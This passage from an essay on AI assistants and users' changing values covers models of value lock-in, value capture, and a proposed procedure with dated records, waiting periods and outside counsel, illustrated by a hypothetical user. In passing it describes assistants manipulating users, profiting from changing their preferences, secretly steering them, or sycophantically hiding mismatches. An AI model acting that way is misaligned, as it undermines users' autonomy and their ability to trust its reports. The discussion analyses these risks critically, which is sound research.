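Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can look welcome if the same numbers come with a different story. If Bob disliked his first concert and then learned to love music, we might be glad that somebody took him. So the assistant's designer has to look beyond the scores to how the change came about, which is what accounts of legitimate change try to assess. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people without a theory of such change manage to help friends who are going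 through it.

### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

The rule that protects every version of a person always permits doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think an assistant following this rule would do nothing far too often. They also think influence is natural and unavoidable. They would let an assistant try to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it changes her. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values.

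One of their limits caps conflict between the layers. They measure how far the layers' recommended actions differ at each step, and the total over time must stay below a tolerance. Another limit caps regret. When the person looks back at the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with how things went must stay below a second tolerance. They also want the assistant to keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence, avoid manipulation and leave people more capable.

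The limit on conflict could hinder someone who is acquiring a value. Callard's music student pinches herself to stay awake, so her wants conflict with her aims all evening. If Lena spends her Saturdays with hens and her Sundays eating roast chicken, the quickest way to reduce the conflict is to give up one of them before she has found out which matters more. The limit on regret relies on the final self, who may approve of whatever changed her, a weakness Carroll and colleagues identified. The ban on manipulation would have to catch such cases, which requires someone to say first which influences are manipulative.

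Kanwal and Tran make a more practical distinction between what the AI does and how developers design the interaction, such as which options it displays and when it asks for an opinion. Asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. In one experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the figures were equivalent. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. Lena has no settled view of how much her career matters, so if her assistant makes her rate its importance, she may start to believe the rating.

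### What a slow record does to a changing person

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have modelled how an assistant with an out-of-date picture of its user could hold her back. The main quantities in their model are the user's values (*V*), the assistant's record of them (*M*), and the values that would best suit her present circumstances (*E*). The record moves towards her values at a rate λ. Her values move towards *E* with strength *w* as she learns from experience, and towards the record with strength α because the assistant keeps treating her as the person the record describes. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant influences her.

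Without random variation and the influence of other people, two equations describe the changes:

- rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)
- rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

Suppose circumstances change steadily, so that *E* moves at speed *v*. Eventually *V* and *M* move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For *M* to move at speed *v*, λ(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the record trails Lena's values by *v*/λ. For *V* to move at speed *v*, the pull forward minus the pull back must also equal *v*:

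*w*(*E* − *V*) − α*v*/λ = *v*

Rearranging this gives the distance between her values and her circumstances:

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ)

This matches the lag that Tomašev and colleagues derive. The table applies it with *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1. Dividing the gap by *v* gives the delay in time steps. The last column comes from solving the same equations for a single sudden change in *E*.

| Assistant | Steady gap | Delay in steps | Steps to close 90% of a sudden gap |
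|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 0.10 | 10 | 23 |
| Influential, learns slowly (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05) | 0.50 | 50 | 134 |
| Influential, learns fast (α = 0.2, λ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 14 | 33 |

If each step were a week, an influential assistant that updates its record slowly would keep Lena almost a year behind her circumstances, compared with ten weeks if she had no assistant. If it had the same influence but updated its record faster, she would be 14 weeks behind. So an assistant that updates very slowly (a very low λ) does far more damage here than one that updates quickly (a high λ).

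In this model, value lock-in delays change but doesn't stop it completely. If circumstances settled down, the record would catch up with Lena, the backward pull would vanish, and she would close the gap. But the delay can be long. When Tomašev and colleagues simulated an extreme shock, people whose assistants had a weak influence on them recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed poorly adapted and kept using their assistants.

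People went on using the assistants because, by assumption, they judge an assistant by how closely it matches their own values. The gap between the two is *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α. With the slow record, the gap is 0.2. At Tomašev and colleagues' default sensitivity, Lena would still rely on the assistant about 82% of the time, though her values were 0.5 out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and a sycophantic assistant could make it worse by hiding even the 0.2 gap.

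The delay grows if circumstances also depend on people's values, as when parliament waits for public opinion before it bans cages. Tomašev and colleagues give a formula for this case. If institutions follow people's values as quickly as people follow circumstances, change is 50% as fast as it would be if institutions ignored opinion. If everyone has an influential assistant whose record updates slowly, change happens at 17% of that speed.

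### What the model leaves out

The main theorem in Tomašev and colleagues is that total error always rises with α, so the best amount of influence is none. They connect this to Pettigrew, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives a person's future selves no weight. But the theorem depends on the assumption that the assistant can only pull people back. A good assistant might also tell Lena how laying hens live now or what has changed in her father's health, which would help her respond to her circumstances faster. If it raised *w* from 0.1 to 0.5, the steady gap would be 0.10 even with strong influence and a slow record, the same as with no assistant.

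A more serious limitation is the assumption that *E* represents the best values to have. Tomašev and colleagues admit that societies can change for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights, and that attachment to old values might then protect people. A German in the 1930s who abandoned his scruples as fast as his neighbours did would have had a very small gap, while an early opponent of slavery would have had a large one because her values did not suit her society.

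The equations also measure adaptation rather than autonomy. A system that secretly pushed Lena towards *E* would close the gap and look like an excellent assistant. The equations also don't count any change in *V* as a lapse, so a record can hardly go wrong by following her too closely. They therefore don't cover a case like Lang's vegetarian, who may only be making excuses.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could reduce its influence when it detects that a person is struggling to adapt, and restore it later. In their simulation, this was not enough on its own. If the record stayed where it was, the assistant pulled people back once its influence returned, so the record also had to update faster while that influence was reduced. A real assistant would need some way to estimate how far a person was from *E*, which nobody can observe directly. Tomašev and colleagues also warn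 that very rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

### Values that shrink when someone writes them down

A fast record is useful only if it describes what the person cares about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when people adopt a simplified, often numerical version of their values and begin to live by it. For example, someone buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy and enjoys walking. Soon she is pacing the hallway at 11 p.m. to reach 10,000 steps, which she doesn't enjoy and which isn't particularly good for her.

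Lena's assistant could do this to her with a counter of days without chicken, which would begin as a fair summary of one thing she cared about. After 40 days, she might skip Sunday lunch with her father to protect the streak, and pay less attention to the birds at the rescue because they don't affect the number.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) use the related term "value collapse" for a drift from a rich set of values towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. They think the usual ways of representing values encourage this drift. A list of preferences shows that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or under pressure from others. Written principles can be too vague to help. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could justify supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas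 instead.

They propose "thick" models, which partly specify what values are and how they fit together. One approach describes a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant would ask what she has in mind, and might learn that she cares more about energy and the joy of moving than about her blood results. Lena's record would then list what she pays attention to, perhaps whether a bird is frightened or whether her father sounds tired on the phone, instead of scores for hens and family.

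Edelman and colleagues report an experiment with this method in which participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Someone who began with "don't do it, as it says in the Bible" found on reflection that they cared whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging for public decisions, but it doesn't show whether the method keeps one person's values from narrowing over several years.

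Thick models could also help distinguish growth from drift. Edelman and colleagues describe one view on which a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an omission or explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Similarly, Lena might decide that her father and the hens both matter because they depend on her. But she might just have found a neat formula that leaves out most of what she loves about him.

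The approach has drawbacks. Its proponents say it is still mostly theoretical, and some versions exclude goals that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. An assistant using one of these versions might dismiss Lena's ambition as a wish for money, even though she loves the work. A long description can also confine a person if she rereads it often enough and tries to resemble it.

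### A candidate procedure

A procedure for an assistant like Lena's would have five parts: dated records, no reward for changing the user, waiting periods, outside counsel and easy reversal. These works support parts of this procedure, but none sets out all of it. The combination and most of the practical details are inferences, and nobody has tested the procedure.

The assistant would keep dated records in Lena's own words. Lang wants advisers to compare what people say with what they said before, and the idea of recording what she attends to comes from Edelman and colleagues. The case for keeping old entries is an inference from how a running average like *M* works. It blends January with June, so it can't show whether Lena changed or the assistant misheard her. It also seems wise to accept "I don't know" as an entry, and to ask rarely, because Kanwal and Tran show that asking itself influences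 people.

The developers would not reward the assistant for changing her. This follows from the case of Bob, where a system benefits from converting him and then counting his satisfaction. They might exclude users' ratings of advice about values from training, and avoid paying the product team according to how long people talk to the assistant. These suggestions are inferences, and they can't guarantee success, since Carroll and colleagues found no rule that was both safe and useful in every case. So outside auditors would have to check whether users who started with similar values were all moving in the same direction.

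Waiting periods would apply to sudden or irreversible changes. They extend Lang's suggestion that an adviser should hold off revising its picture when the evidence is unclear. But the record doesn't change during a wait, so if the assistant kept advising Lena from the old entry, it would pull her back when she might be changing. It should therefore stop using the disputed value for or against anything during the wait, then update the record before using the value again. This recommendation is an inference from the simulation in which reducing an assistant's influence failed because its record lagged behind.

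Lena would also choose one or two people in advance to serve as outside counsel. Lang notes that an adviser doesn't see the rest of its user's life, and that isolated people are more vulnerable to its influence, but doesn't go as far as giving named people a place in the procedure. They could question Lena and the assistant and, with her permission, read the record, but they could not decide for her. They should not all want the same thing from her.

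Finally, reversal should be easy. Lena could correct an entry, hide it, restore last month's grocery list, or take her records to another company. This resembles Ammann's requirement that people be able to stop or redirect a change, but it covers only the assistant's settings and actions. Restoring an old file wouldn't undo the changes in Lena herself, and an assistant that tried to undo them would be wrongly holding her to her past.

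The procedure must also specify who may change these rules. Lang argues that an adviser can't let users personalise its method for judging whether they have changed, because it would have to use that method to approve the method's replacement. A workable compromise, again an inference, is to let Lena lengthen, shorten or abolish her waiting periods, with any new length applying only from the next decision.

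### A year with Lena

Suppose Lena adopts this procedure in January. She writes that she minds when a hen looks frightened, that she worries when her father sounds tired, and that she doesn't know how much her job matters. The assistant records all three with the date and leaves the last one open.

In March, work is hard. She orders chicken on four nights out of five and tells the assistant to stop going on about hens, because she doesn't care about them. Under the procedure, the assistant orders the chicken and asks her once whether the January entry was wrong, has stopped being true, or is too much to live up to at the moment. She says she is too tired to think about it, so it marks the entry as unsettled and doesn't mention hens for six weeks. An anchored assistant would have quoted the January entry to her every evening, while a chasing one would have deleted it and started recommending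 chicken.

In June, Lena spends a weekend nursing a sick bird and announces that she will resign and work at the rescue. This decision is sudden, large and hard to undo, so the two-week wait she agreed to in January applies. The assistant will still draft her resignation letter if she wants it, and she can send it herself at any time. She has named two counsellors, a friend at the rescue and a former colleague. The friend needs staff and thinks it is a wonderful idea. The colleague, who left a similar job two years ago, asks what Lena would do on a wet Tuesday in February. Lena decides to ask for a four-day week.

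By October she has gone to the rescue on most Saturdays. She has noticed that she feels the same about ducks on crowded farms, but isn't sure about wild birds. She asks the assistant to leave chicken off her usual order and adds a new entry below January's. The assistant did not produce this change, though its question in March may have contributed to it.

The procedure could still hold Lena to her old values, because it requires explanations, and people who are just beginning to value something are bad at giving them. In June, Lena might only have been able to say that working with the birds felt right. Huck would have done worse, since every reason he could state counted against helping Jim. The waits therefore have to end automatically. If Lena says the same thing after the two weeks, the assistant should record it and act on it, however poor her explanation.

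The assistant could also keep adjusting to her as her values change, too gradually for any waiting period to apply. If her concern for her father fell by half a point on a ten-point scale every month, no monthly change would look sudden, but after a year it would have fallen by six points. The assistant could catch this by comparing each entry with one from a year earlier as well as with the previous one. It would then ask her whether she had noticed, and accept that she might be content with the change.

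Steering is the hardest to rule out. Every question about hens reminds Lena of them, and nobody asks about the choir she might have joined. More open questions, such as what has been on her mind lately, would help a little. Her counsellors also steer her, but she knows what they want.

Designers can check the procedure by imagining Lena changing in the opposite direction. If her concern for hens fades by the time she is 36, the assistant should ask as many questions and wait as long as it did when the concern grew. If it asked one question when she began to care but asks six before it treats her as having stopped, its designers have favored one outcome over the other.
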